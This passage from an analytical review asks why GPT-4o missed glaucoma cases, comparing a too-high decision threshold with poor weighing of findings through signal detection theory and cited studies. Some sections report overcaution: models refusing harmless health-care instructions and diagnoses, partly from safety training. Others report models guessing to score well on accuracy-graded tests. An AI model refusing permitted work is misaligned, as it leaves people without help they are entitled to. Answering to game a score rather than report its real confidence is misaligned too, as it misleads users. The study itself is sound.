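The 12% changes with the assumed share of sick patients, *p*. It becomes 15% at *p* = 9% and 11% at *p* = 11%. Other rows change less. With three indicators, for example, the LLM decider's recall stays between 47% and 48% over the same range. The small number of sick patients matters more. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 26% for 5 out of 40, and about 47% to 76% for 25 out of 40. The intervals are wide but don't overlap, so the gap between the two deciders is unlikely to come from the choice of photographs. They don't account for the possibility that GPT-4o would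 answer differently if run again.

The labels also favour deciders that rely on the cup-to-disc ratio. Orlando and colleagues took the diagnoses from full clinical records, including eye pressure and visual field tests. A glaucoma case had to show damage to the optic nerve, which they defined as a ratio above 0.7, thinning of the nerve fibre layer, or both. Because the ratio was part of how glaucoma was defined, any decider would be expected to lose some recall without it. The weighted score still found five times as many glaucoma cases as GPT-4o did from the same two indicators.

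### A lower F1 without more withholding

Adding haemorrhage to the other three indicators lowered the LLM decider's F1 but raised its recall from 47% to 66%. In a set of 400 photographs, that means finding about 26 of the 40 sick patients instead of 19. False alarms rose from 3 to roughly 50, which cut precision from 86% to about 34%. If false alarms had stayed at 3, the higher recall would have raised F1 to about 75.

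The haemorrhage finding alone flagged 104 of the 360 healthy eyes, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation. A decider that answers "sick" too readily can therefore have a low F1, so a low F1 alone does not show that a decider is conservative.

The problem would be worse in ordinary screening, where glaucoma is rarer. Orlando and colleagues report that it affects about 4% of people aged 40 to 80 worldwide. If recall and specificity stayed the same, the LLM decider's F1 at that prevalence would be about 57 with three indicators and 26 with all four.

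### Hedges among the missed cases

The recovered recalls depend on the original study's scoring rule. Without the cup-to-disc ratio, the LLM decider has 370 "no" answers, 35 of them about sick patients. The published scores are the same whether GPT-4o answered "no" or hedged and the summary agent turned the hedge into "no". If all 370 were hedges, coverage was 7.5%, and GPT-4o never called a sick patient healthy. If none were hedges, coverage was 100%, and it wrongly cleared 35 of the 40 sick patients.

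GPT-4o's scores without the system (balanced accuracy 56.4, F1 21.1) leave the same uncertainty. The formula is very unstable here because *F* is close to 2*p*, which makes the denominator nearly zero. However, only one pair of whole numbers fits the scores, with 12 of the 40 sick patients found and 62 false alarms. GPT-4o therefore answered "sick" for 74 of the 400 photographs. The other 326 could include many of the refusals that Wang and colleagues reported in the first version.

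## The view that models demand too much before saying yes

A model can assess the evidence correctly and still miss many sick patients if it answers "sick" only when the evidence is nearly conclusive. On this view, GPT-4o missed so many glaucoma cases because its decision threshold was too high.

A high threshold could produce both patterns that Wang and colleagues described. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds start at 1 to 9, and that doctors check four independent indicators. Each abnormal indicator multiplies the odds of disease by 4, each normal one divides them by 4, and a missing one leaves them unchanged.

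| Findings | Probability of disease |
|---|---:|
| Four abnormal | 97% |
| Three abnormal, one missing | 88% |
| Three abnormal, one normal | 64% |

A decider with a threshold of 50% answers "sick" in all three cases. With a threshold of 90%, it answers "sick" only when all four indicators are abnormal. One missing or normal finding seems to keep it from giving the diagnosis, although it weighs every finding correctly.

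### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the quality of a judgement from the readiness to say "yes". It assumes that each patient shows some amount of evidence for disease. Sick patients show more on average than healthy ones, but the two groups overlap. *Discrimination* is the distance between the two averages, divided by the spread within each group. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence at which the decider starts to answer "sick", measured from the midpoint between the averages.

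Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for discrimination *d′* and criterion *c*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

In diagnosis, the hit rate *H* is recall and the false-alarm rate *FA* is 1 minus specificity. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A decider that cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones has a *d′* of 0. A positive *c* means the decider is conservative, or biased toward saying no.

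The decider in the earlier example found 80 of 100 sick patients and raised 20 false alarms among 900 healthy ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.84 + 2.01 = 2.85 and a *c* of 0.58. If it became cautious enough to find only 40 of the sick patients, with the same *d′*, its false alarms would fall from 20 to about 1. A higher bar therefore reduces both correct and false positives. If recall falls and false alarms do not, the decider has become worse at telling the two groups apart. A high bar can't explain the extra false alarms GPT-4o raised when the cup-to-disc ratio was missing.

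These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally among the sick and the healthy. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal variation in every language model tested. When the variation is unequal, moving only the threshold changes the calculated *d′*, so small differences in *d′* mean little.

### Models that can tell but rarely say "yes"

Some language models seem to discriminate well but still rarely give a positive answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. None identified more than 16% of the AI messages with any of five prompts. But the confidence ratings of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. A lower threshold for answering "AI" would have helped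 that model, but not GPT-5.4-mini, which also rarely answered "AI" but whose ratings ranked the messages backwards (AUC 0.20 to 0.34).

Dong and colleagues tested whether a larger group of models could judge when to act. Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and ask whether using the tool is wise. The same tool also appears in a situation it would make worse. A fixed rule determines the right answer and how strongly the evidence supports it. Of the 21 open models whose criterion for saying "yes" they could measure well, 18 said "yes" less often than the rule warranted, and the median model approved only about half of the helpful actions.

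They could also move the criterion without retraining, by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. They tested this on five models with a separate set of questions about when to use a software tool. Mistral-Small-24B's tool use rose from 37% of cases to 55%, and its *c* fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Its accuracy fell by about three points because it also used the tool more often when it shouldn't have. In a related experiment that changed the models' weights, balanced accuracy rose by up to six points for models that had started out conservative, and usually fell or stayed about the same for the others.

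However, the amount of evidence a model demands before saying yes on one task is a poor guide to how much it demands on another. The criterion that Dong and colleagues measured with physical tools barely correlated with the same models' criterion on three of four other tests. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had criteria of opposite sign. Models' caution on other tasks makes it plausible that they demand a lot of evidence before giving a diagnosis, but only a test on patients' findings can establish this.

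### Training that rewards caution

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples of such requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models also learn to associate refusal with harmless wording in those examples, and then refuse harmless requests that contain it. A model could refuse to give a diagnosis for the same reason, if the request resembles requests for medical advice that it has learned to decline. This could explain why GPT-4o refused to diagnose heart disease from an ultrasound image.

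Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests in health care. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a health-care robot. The models refused 11.9% of these on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%. Models that refused more harmless instructions were not noticeably better at refusing harmful ones.

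Answering a medical question is quite different from controlling a robot, and models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, never in English and most often in Zulu, at 2%. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused. These figures count only replies with no substantive information, so they would exclude a reply that discussed the illness at length without committing to an answer.

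*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) used a broader definition of refusal that included vague answers and general safety advice. The researchers gave models medical questions with altered evidence or none. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check 1,600 of the answers and found no refusals. When the evidence was absent, the models usually answered anyway, in the required format.

Models also commit readily when asked for several diagnoses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, gave 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms to seven models and 22 gastroenterologists. They asked for a list of possible diagnoses and the single most likely one. The models answered every case in each of four rounds and listed 4.4 to 5.6 diagnoses on average, compared with 1.4 for the physicians. GPT-4o listed an average of 5.3,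 and its most likely diagnosis was right 42.9% of the time. Listing a disease as possible takes less confidence than answering "sick", but the models also committed to a single most likely diagnosis.

Outright refusal therefore probably doesn't cause most missed diagnoses in models that receive written findings. Training could still make a model hedge more or require stronger evidence. OpenAI's guidance for its models might encourage this because, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), it ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A model that follows this ranking should sometimes withhold a diagnosis, but the ranking doesn't specify how sure the model must be before it answers.

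### A leaning towards "no" or towards doing nothing

People often judge harm caused by acting more severely than the same harm caused by doing nothing. Psychologists call this *omission bias*. A diagnosis of "sick" usually leads to treatment, so a model with this bias might prefer "healthy" in doubtful cases.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found omission bias in language models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes their four experiments. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. Compared with 285 people from a representative US sample, the models favoured inaction more in the dilemmas, even when acting would have helped more people. The models, unlike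 the people, also showed a *yes–no bias*, a tendency to answer "no" even when a rewording had reversed what "no" meant.

In the last experiment, the version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version with only its initial training on text showed neither. A third version, trained on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither. These results fit the idea that chatbot training makes models reluctant to say "yes", although they come from only one family of models.

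The finding is harder to apply to the glaucoma study. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the only model that didn't lean towards "no". Results on moral dilemmas are also fragile. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". MIRA also erred towards action when it recommended unnecessary hospital admissions.

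A yes–no bias may come from a preference for the word "no", for the option in a certain position, or for the negative verdict itself. Huang (2026) separated these causes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels. Only a preference for the negative verdict would make a model favour "healthy" however the question was asked.

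Huang tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas and found large differences between them. On a scale where −1 means that the model always answers "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without step-by-step reasoning. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of that score and the position of the options for the rest, and the model had no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no yes–no bias (−0.08) but clearly preferred the affirmative verdict (+0.42), the opposite of what we would expect from a model that demands too much before saying yes. Dong and colleagues also reversed their questions, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "no". They found that the other 12 were still conservative after correcting for that preference.

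Huang also found that these biases almost disappeared on dilemmas where a model strongly favoured one answer and were largest where it was nearly undecided. If diagnosis works the same way, a bias towards "no" would have little effect on diagnoses when the findings are clear and much more when they conflict. This would fit the hesitation Wang and colleagues reported, although a model that sensibly weighed three abnormal findings against one normal one would often not be close to undecided.

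Letting a model answer in its own words removes much of the problem. When Huang did this and had other models record the decision, 97.5% of the replies contained a clear commitment. The recording models came from two families, which agreed on 99.3% of replies and disagreed only about whether a reply committed to anything. The summary agent in the glaucoma study had a similar job, so a preference for the word "no" is less likely to have shaped GPT-4o's own reply. But that agent had no way to record a lack of commitment, the one point on which Huang's recording models disagreed.

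### What the prompt asks for

Rewording a question can greatly change the share of positive answers, even when the evidence stays the same. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models binary questions about legal texts. One version offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", and another asked whether the clause was valid, yes or no. In English, switching from two options to yes/no reduced GPT-4o's positive answers from 2,129 to 1,249 out of 3,394, or from 63% to 37%. Negative answers rose in all five models, by 31% to 203%.

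The results for a third wording, which asked whether the model *disagreed* that the clause was valid, are evidence against Braun's conclusion that the models prefer the word "no". Here "yes" meant that the clause was void, so a preference for "no" should have produced more "valid" answers than the two-option version did. Instead, GPT-4o's negative verdicts rose from 1,265 to 1,918, and the other four models also gave more of them. The models may have leaned towards the negative verdict, as they must if the high-bar view is right. Or they may have chosen "valid" more often in the two-option version because that option came first, an advantage it didn't have in the other wordings.

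Whatever its cause, the effect reverses in German, where the same change to a yes/no question raised GPT-4o's positive answers from 132 to 283 out of 755. This makes it a weak basis for predicting how the model would answer a question about an eye.

Instructions can also directly set a high threshold for a diagnosis. In the consultation system MeDxAgent, the component that picks the final diagnoses is instructed to "exclude diagnoses contradicted by absent symptoms or objective findings". Few patients have every typical symptom of their disease, so a model that took this literally could reject a diagnosis that several abnormal findings support because of one normal finding. The glaucoma decider's unpublished prompt could have contained a similar instruction.

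The instruction probably doesn't cause withholding in MeDxAgent itself, because the component must return exactly three diagnoses. Ruling one out only makes room for another. Other prompts in the system forbid the answer "healthy" and ask for low-confidence diagnoses when information is insufficient. The effect of the instruction is unknown because Sanghvi and colleagues compare whole components and ways of questioning the patient, not single lines of this prompt.

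A different instruction in the same system does require strong evidence to end the consultation early. Stopping requires a confidence of 95% or more, which the prompt reserves for "definitive or pathognomonic evidence", meaning evidence that settles the diagnosis or occurs in only one disease. Of the 4,421 cases, 88.9% ran to the turn limit. Most case descriptions probably contained no such evidence, so the model may have been following its instructions.

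### Costs and prevalence that nobody states

A positive *c* doesn't prove that a decider's bar is too high. The right bar depends on how common the disease is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a false alarm costs *A* and a missed case costs *M*, the expected cost is lowest when the decider answers "sick" above a probability of

*A* / (*A* + *M*).

With equal costs the threshold is 50%, and if a missed case is nine times as bad it is 10%. Signal detection theory expresses the same rule as a criterion. With equal variation in the two groups and a share *p* of patients who are sick, the best value is

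*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)*A* / (*pM*)] / *d′*.

For the earlier decider, with *d′* = 2.85 and *p* = 10%, the best *c* is 0.77 if both mistakes are equally bad, so its actual *c* of 0.58 is slightly too low. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best *c* is 0, and 0.58 is too conservative. With *c* at 0, the decider would find 92 of the 100 sick patients instead of 80, but would wrongly flag about 69 of the 900 healthy ones instead of 20.

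A model that receives only a list of findings has to supply these numbers itself. It might use the low rate of glaucoma in the general population, even though a doctor has already referred the patients it sees. It might also treat a false diagnosis as worse than a missed one because the prompt does not mention the harm of missing one. Its answers would then look too cautious to a researcher who weighs the two mistakes differently, even if it handled the evidence perfectly.

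Telling the model how common the disease is might not fully solve this. Laubrock compared six open models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and told them what share of the texts an AI had written. The models adjusted their answers too little before post-training, and most adjusted too much after it. If the same happened in diagnosis, a model told that only 10% of patients were sick would require even more evidence to diagnose the disease than that share justifies. But post-training also lowered the models' *d′* by an average of 0.34, so it can worsen a model's judgements as well as change how much evidence it requires.

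### Grading that rewards guessing

The main argument against this view is that developers have strong reasons to train models to answer too readily. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers use such tests to choose and improve their models, so models learn to guess.

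The later paper by Kalai and colleagues gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

They also tested whether models adjust when the prompt states the scoring rule. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions under several rules. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and no answer scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *L* / (1 + *L*). This threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. All four models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but they still answered too many. At both of these penalties they scored below zero, so they would have done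 better by never answering.

This is good evidence against the idea that language models are cautious in general. But recalling a fact is a different task from weighing findings already in the prompt, so the same model could guess at a date and still hedge about a patient. Training on tests could encourage it to guess when recalling facts, and training on conversations about health could make it hedge about diagnoses.

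A habit of guessing can also lower recall. Kalai and colleagues study the choice between answering and declining to answer, but a model that always answers must still choose between "sick" and "healthy". If it was trained only for accuracy and assigns a patient a 40% chance of disease, its best guess is "healthy". When only one patient in ten is sick and the evidence is weak, most guesses will be "healthy", and the model will miss many sick patients without ever hedging.

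A model that has learned to avoid wrong answers can also miss the same patients by withholding an answer. With a penalty of 9, it should answer "sick" when the probability of disease is above 90%, "healthy" when it is below 10%, and "cannot tell" in between. The patient with three abnormal findings and one normal one had a 64% probability of disease, so the answer is "cannot tell". If researchers record that as "no", the patient counts as a missed case, although the model estimated that disease was more likely than not.

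## The view that models combine findings badly

A model that gives the findings the wrong weights can miss sick patients even if its decision threshold is sensible. Lowering the threshold would then help little, because the patients just below it would not be the ones most likely to be sick.

The best argument for this view comes from the glaucoma study, in which a language model supplied the weights for the score that beat GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues do not name that model, though GPT-4o filled most of the other roles in their system. Either way, a language model could generate suitable weights for the findings, but GPT-4o did not apply that knowledge when it received the findings directly, and its diagnoses were much worse than those produced by simply adding up the weights.

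That knowledge was rough, however, since the printed weights rank the rim above atrophy. The formula probably did better than GPT-4o because it applied its weights the same way to every patient, and perhaps also because it had a threshold of 0.4, which GPT-4o lacked. If the threshold explains most of the gap, this view reduces to the high-bar view. Separating the two explanations requires looking at which mistakes GPT-4o made.

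### A worked example of conflicting findings

A *likelihood ratio* compares how often a finding occurs in sick patients with how often it occurs in healthy ones. Under Bayes' theorem, each new finding multiplies the odds of disease by its likelihood ratio. The ratio for an abnormal finding is recall / (1 − specificity), and for a normal one it is (1 − recall) / specificity. The recovered figures for each indicator alone give these values:

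| Indicator | Likelihood ratio if abnormal | Likelihood ratio if normal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cup-to-disc ratio | 16.2 | 0.338 |
| Rim thickness | 2.21 | 0.366 |
| Atrophy around the disc | 108 | 0.376 |
| Disc haemorrhage | 2.17 | 0.528 |

Suppose a patient has an abnormal cup-to-disc ratio, a haemorrhage and a normal rim, and nobody has checked for atrophy. With 10% of patients sick, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become

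(1/9) × 16.2 × 2.17 × 0.366 ≈ 1.43,

which is a probability of about 59%. The normal rim matters, since without it the probability would be about 80%, but it does not cancel the other two findings. If atrophy turns out to be abnormal as well, the odds rise to about 154 and the probability to more than 99%. The figure of 108 for atrophy rests on only 2 false alarms among 360 healthy eyes. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 2%, near the top of its margin of error, the probability would still be about 98%.

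The same calculation applies to the pattern that Wang and colleagues described, in which one of four findings is normal and the rest are abnormal. The probability of glaucoma is 76% if atrophy is absent, 95% if the cup-to-disc ratio is normal, and over 99% if the rim is normal or haemorrhage is absent. A model that weighed the findings correctly and required 90% certainty would withhold the diagnosis only for the patient without atrophy.

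These numbers assume that the findings are independent among the sick and among the healthy, so that once we know whether a patient is sick, one finding doesn't help predict another. That is surely false for the cup-to-disc ratio and the rim, because the system measures both from the same outlines and a wide cup leaves less room for a rim. *BayesPath* (2026), which applies Bayesian updating to microscope slides, notes that treating related observations as independent counts the same evidence more than once. One remedy is to reduce each observation's influence, for example by taking the square root of its likelihood ratio, which halves its weight on a logarithmic scale. Some hesitation would then be reasonable, because the first patient's probability falls from 59% to about 28%, and the range for patients with one normal finding out of four falls to between 38% and 83%.

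GPT-4o also had no access to these ratios, since they come from the test results. Still, wrongly treating findings as independent does not always lead to bad decisions. Multiplying likelihood ratios in this way is called *naive Bayes*, and *MoBayes* (2026) describes an early naive Bayes program that outperformed senior surgeons on acute abdominal pain when given structured signs and symptoms.

### Testing an all-must-agree rule

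If one normal finding were enough to stop GPT-4o from diagnosing glaucoma, the model would answer "sick" only when every available indicator was abnormal. The published scores allow a test of this all-must-agree rule. If the findings are independent among sick patients, the rule's recall is the product of the recalls for each finding alone. For the cup-to-disc ratio and atrophy, that product is 0.676 × 0.626 ≈ 42%. GPT-4o's recall, as recovered from those scores, is 41%.

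The rule also limits false alarms. It flags a healthy person only when every indicator does, so it never raises more false alarms than the indicator that raises the fewest. The table assumes 40 sick and 360 healthy patients.

| Indicators supplied | Recall under the rule (%) | GPT-4o's recall (%) | Most false alarms possible under the rule | GPT-4o's false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cup-to-disc ratio, rim thickness | 51 | 45 | 15 | 7 |
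| Cup-to-disc ratio, atrophy | 42 | 41 | 2 | 7 |
| Rim thickness, atrophy | 48 | 12 | 2 | 25 |
| Cup-to-disc ratio, rim thickness, atrophy | 32 | 47 | 2 | 3 |
| All four | 20 | 66 | 2 | about 50 |

The all-must-agree rule fits the first row well. In the second row, it fits the recall almost exactly but not the false alarms. With three indicators, recall is higher than the rule predicts, though this could happen if the findings tend to be abnormal in the same patients. With all four, the rule fails however the findings are related, because its recall could not exceed the 62% of sick patients who had a haemorrhage finding. GPT-4o also found more sick patients after it received the fourth finding, but under the rule an extra finding can never increase the number of patients diagnosed.

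The failure is worse without the cup-to-disc ratio, and showing this doesn't require assuming that the findings are independent. About 30 of the 40 sick patients had an abnormal rim and 25 had abnormal atrophy, so at least 15 had both. GPT-4o answered "sick" for only 5 of the 40, so it missed at least 10 sick patients in whom both available findings were abnormal. It also answered "sick" for 25 healthy people, at most 2 of whom had abnormal atrophy. No threshold on a sensible sum of the two findings would classify the first group as healthy and the second as sick.

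This is the strongest evidence in the study that GPT-4o combined findings badly, but it depends on GPT-4o having received the same categories as the formula. If it received the fuller descriptions instead, those may have made some "abnormal" findings look weak. Some of the healthy people it flagged may also have had an uncertain atrophy finding.

### Strictness and discrimination

The recovered recalls and specificities also give the discrimination *d′*, which measures how well a decider separates the sick from the healthy, and the criterion *c*, which measures how much evidence it requires to diagnose disease.

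| Indicators supplied | LLM decider: *d′* | Weighted score: *d′* | LLM decider: *c* | Weighted score: *c* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cup-to-disc ratio, rim thickness | 1.94 | 2.26 | 1.10 | −0.09 |
| Cup-to-disc ratio, atrophy | 1.84 | 3.10 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| Rim thickness, atrophy | 0.33 | 2.45 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| Cup-to-disc ratio, rim thickness, atrophy | 2.34 | 2.95 | 1.24 | 0.54 |
| All four | 1.48 | 2.77 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

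The first row fits the high-bar view, since the two deciders separate patients about equally well and GPT-4o is far stricter. With three indicators, GPT-4o is much stricter and also somewhat less discriminating. There were only 40 sick patients, so each *d′* has a margin of error of roughly half a point, and the gap of 0.6 in the three-indicator row could be chance. The difference in strictness is too large to be explained by chance.

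In the bottom row, by contrast, with all four indicators, GPT-4o was about as strict as the weighted score but discriminated far less well. Adding haemorrhage lowered GPT-4o's *d′* from 2.34 to 1.48, but lowered the score's only from 2.95 to 2.77. A decider that weighs findings well should lose little when an unreliable finding is added, because it can give that finding little weight.

In the row without the cup-to-disc ratio, GPT-4o's discrimination nearly disappears, with a *d′* of 0.33 that could be zero. The weighted score reached 2.45 with the same two indicators, and atrophy alone has a *d′* of 2.85. Strictness alone cannot explain GPT-4o's result, because the weighted score was fairly strict here too. If the score used the weights and threshold from the printed case, it gave "sick" only when the rim was abnormal and atrophy was abnormal or uncertain.

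Neither view accounts for all five rows. GPT-4o needed more evidence for a diagnosis than the weighted score did in four of them, and in three of those four it was also much worse at telling sick patients from the rest. These figures come from one table about one model, probably tested on the same 40 sick patients each time. GPT-4o's rows for the ratio with atrophy and for all four indicators are less certain than the others, because no whole-number counts of patients match their scores. Without the ratio, GPT-4o's *d′* stays between 0.28 and 0.37 if 9% to 11% of patients are sick.

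### Conflicting findings in intensive care

Two studies of intensive-care patients test models on findings that are hard to reconcile. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 13 language models can tell if a patient has a named disease from 448 measurements taken in the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. The test covers 200 diseases and includes two kinds of matched pairs. In a divergence pair, two patients look alike but only one has the disease. In a convergence pair, both have the disease but look very different. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both patients correctly.

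Every model was better at recognising that a disease was absent than that it was present. Recall ranged from 23% to 50% and specificity from 69% to 85%. GPT-4o scored highest on both, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.0 and a *c* of about 0.5. In the divergence pairs, it was right about 68% of individual patients but got both patients right in only 37% of pairs. Yu and colleagues call the pattern across models a "conservative bias", but caution can't be the whole problem, because Mistral-7B answered "yes" for 31% of the patients without the disease and only 23% of those with it, and would have done better with its answers reversed.

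A supplementary analysis supports the high-bar view less than it first seems to. Lowering the threshold on the models' stated confidence from 0.5 to between 0.43 and 0.48 raised recall by 10 to 15 points, and GPT-4o's recall rose from 52% to 65%. But Yu and colleagues chose each threshold so that the share of sick patients missed would equal the share of healthy patients flagged. GPT-4o's specificity at its new threshold should therefore also be about 65%, well below the 85% it had overall. The lower threshold found more of the sick but raised many more false alarms, and balanced accuracy did not improve.

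Yu and colleagues also sorted 128,904 wrong answers by the explanations that the models gave. The largest group, 34.0%, mentioned separate clues but failed to put them together. Another 23.1% gave clues the wrong weight, 22.7% involved confusion with a patient's other illnesses, and 20.3% disregarded an important measurement. All four categories describe faults in handling evidence, and none covers an answer that weighed everything correctly and then demanded too much certainty. The results would therefore seem to support the bad-weighing view even if some of the wrong answers were of that kind. The printed examples are also a problem, because five of the seven from convergence pairs favour the diagnosis, which is the right answer for every patient in those pairs.

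Some of the scores are also impossible. Mistral-7B is reported to have accepted the diagnosis for 15.6% of the patients in convergence pairs, but for both patients in 28.0% of the pairs, which would mean accepting it for at least 28.0% of the patients. Qwen2.5-14B's scores have a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. The overall tendency to answer "no" appears in all 13 models and is probably real, but the pair scores and the breakdown of errors are less reliable.

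In five of the 13 printed cases, from Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the model's explanation was that it answered "yes" partly to avoid missing a diagnosis. GPT-4o, for example, had no imaging to show a blocked artery but answered "yes" for this reason. The printed system prompt instructs the model to use only the supplied data and to answer "yes" or "no" even if uncertain, with no instruction to avoid missed diagnoses. Models that answer "no" too often overall can therefore answer "yes" on weak evidence in particular cases, which is hard to explain with a single high threshold for "yes".

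The second study, *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested models on 1,000 cases selected because the patient seemed calm and free of pain but had dangerously low blood pressure. The models received 22 measurements and had to predict whether the patient's organ function would worsen within 12 hours, which it did in half of the cases.

| Model, answering in one step | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
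|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.8 | 83.4 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 38.0 | 60.0 | 49.0 |
| LLaDA2.1-Flash | 93.9 | 6.9 | 50.4 |

All three models performed close to chance, but GPT-OSS mostly predicted that patients would stay stable and LLaDA mostly predicted that they would get worse. Conflict between findings did not produce these leanings, because they persisted when Liu and colleagues tested 200 other cases in which the patient's appearance and blood pressure both gave cause for concern. GPT-OSS had a recall of only 22% on those cases, and LLaDA's was 85%. The task was also very hard. The best of three classifiers they trained on labelled cases reached a balanced accuracy of only 61%, so poor weighing of findings can explain only part of the models' failure.

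The paper's own system, which divides the decision into stages, raised the recall of GPT-OSS from 19.8% to 52.2%. Specificity fell from 83.4% to 57.0%, so balanced accuracy rose by only three points. Most of the change came from the model answering "yes" more often, and it became only slightly better at distinguishing patients who had the condition from those who did not.

Models did better in a more direct test of how they weigh conflicting findings. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, showed five small open models every possible subset of six or eight findings from each case. They measured how strongly each model preferred one diagnosis over its nearest rival, to identify when two or three findings together had an effect beyond their separate effects. Conflicts, in which evidence for one disease lowered support for another, made up 46% to 52%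 of the strength of these joint effects. Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong effects, including 40 conflicts, and judged 36 of the conflicts clinically valid, 4 questionable and none invalid.

All 11 effects that the reviewers rejected involved absent findings. In some cases, stating that a patient had *not* travelled recently increased a model's support for asthma or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. This suggests that models can misuse a negative finding even when they handle conflict between positive ones sensibly. It does not show how they would treat a normal rim among several abnormal findings, because an effect can have the right direction and still be much too strong.

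### More findings and a different order

A model that weighs evidence well should usually do better with more of it, but GPT-4o did worse when given both the cup-to-disc ratio and atrophy than when given either alone. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, had already found something similar in the Llama 2 family of models, which is now several generations old. They used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed gallbladder inflammation 18.5 points more accurately from the patient's history and imaging reports than from the full record. For pancreatitis, its accuracy was 21.6 points higher with only the history and laboratory results.

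Changing the order of the same information also changed accuracy, by up to 18.0 points for one model and disease. Removing normal laboratory results generally helped, which fits the idea that normal findings make models less likely to reach a diagnosis. But these models were also bad at reading the results. When Llama 2 Chat was given a low laboratory value and its normal range, it recognised the value as low only 26.5% of the time. A model that mistakes a low value for a normal one can reach the wrong answer even if it weighs the findings correctly.

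Newer models still react to the order of the evidence. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,050 cases one observation at a time to nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6. After each observation, a model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Reordering the early evidence changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, including those where a model switched between answering and never answering.

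Feng and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave every diagnosis. In cases still open when the evidence became sufficient, the models gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86, and the order of the evidence barely changed their probabilities. Much of the difference therefore arose when the models decided whether to commit to a diagnosis, which is some evidence against the view that they weigh findings badly. Misleading evidence did affect the weighing, however. A strongly misleading observation cut accuracy by up to 26.7 points compared with a weakly misleading one, and it could shift a model's probabilities even after the evidence had settled the case.

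GPT-4o has been tested less thoroughly in this way. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, Subedi (2025) added irrelevant details, such as a patient's collection of vintage teacups, to ten invented cases. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in three, though ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate. A model that combines findings badly can also give a wrong diagnosis instead of withholding one. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), a model diagnosed lung cancer from early scans and cell samples, although the lesion later shrank and a biopsy pointed to a form of pneumonia.

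### How far models move their estimates

A model might recognise that a finding points towards disease but raise its estimate too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that every model tested changed its probabilities by less than the theorem requires, though larger models followed the theorem more closely. If GPT-4o did this with glaucoma, its estimates would stay too close to the 10% it should start from, and it would miss many sick patients.

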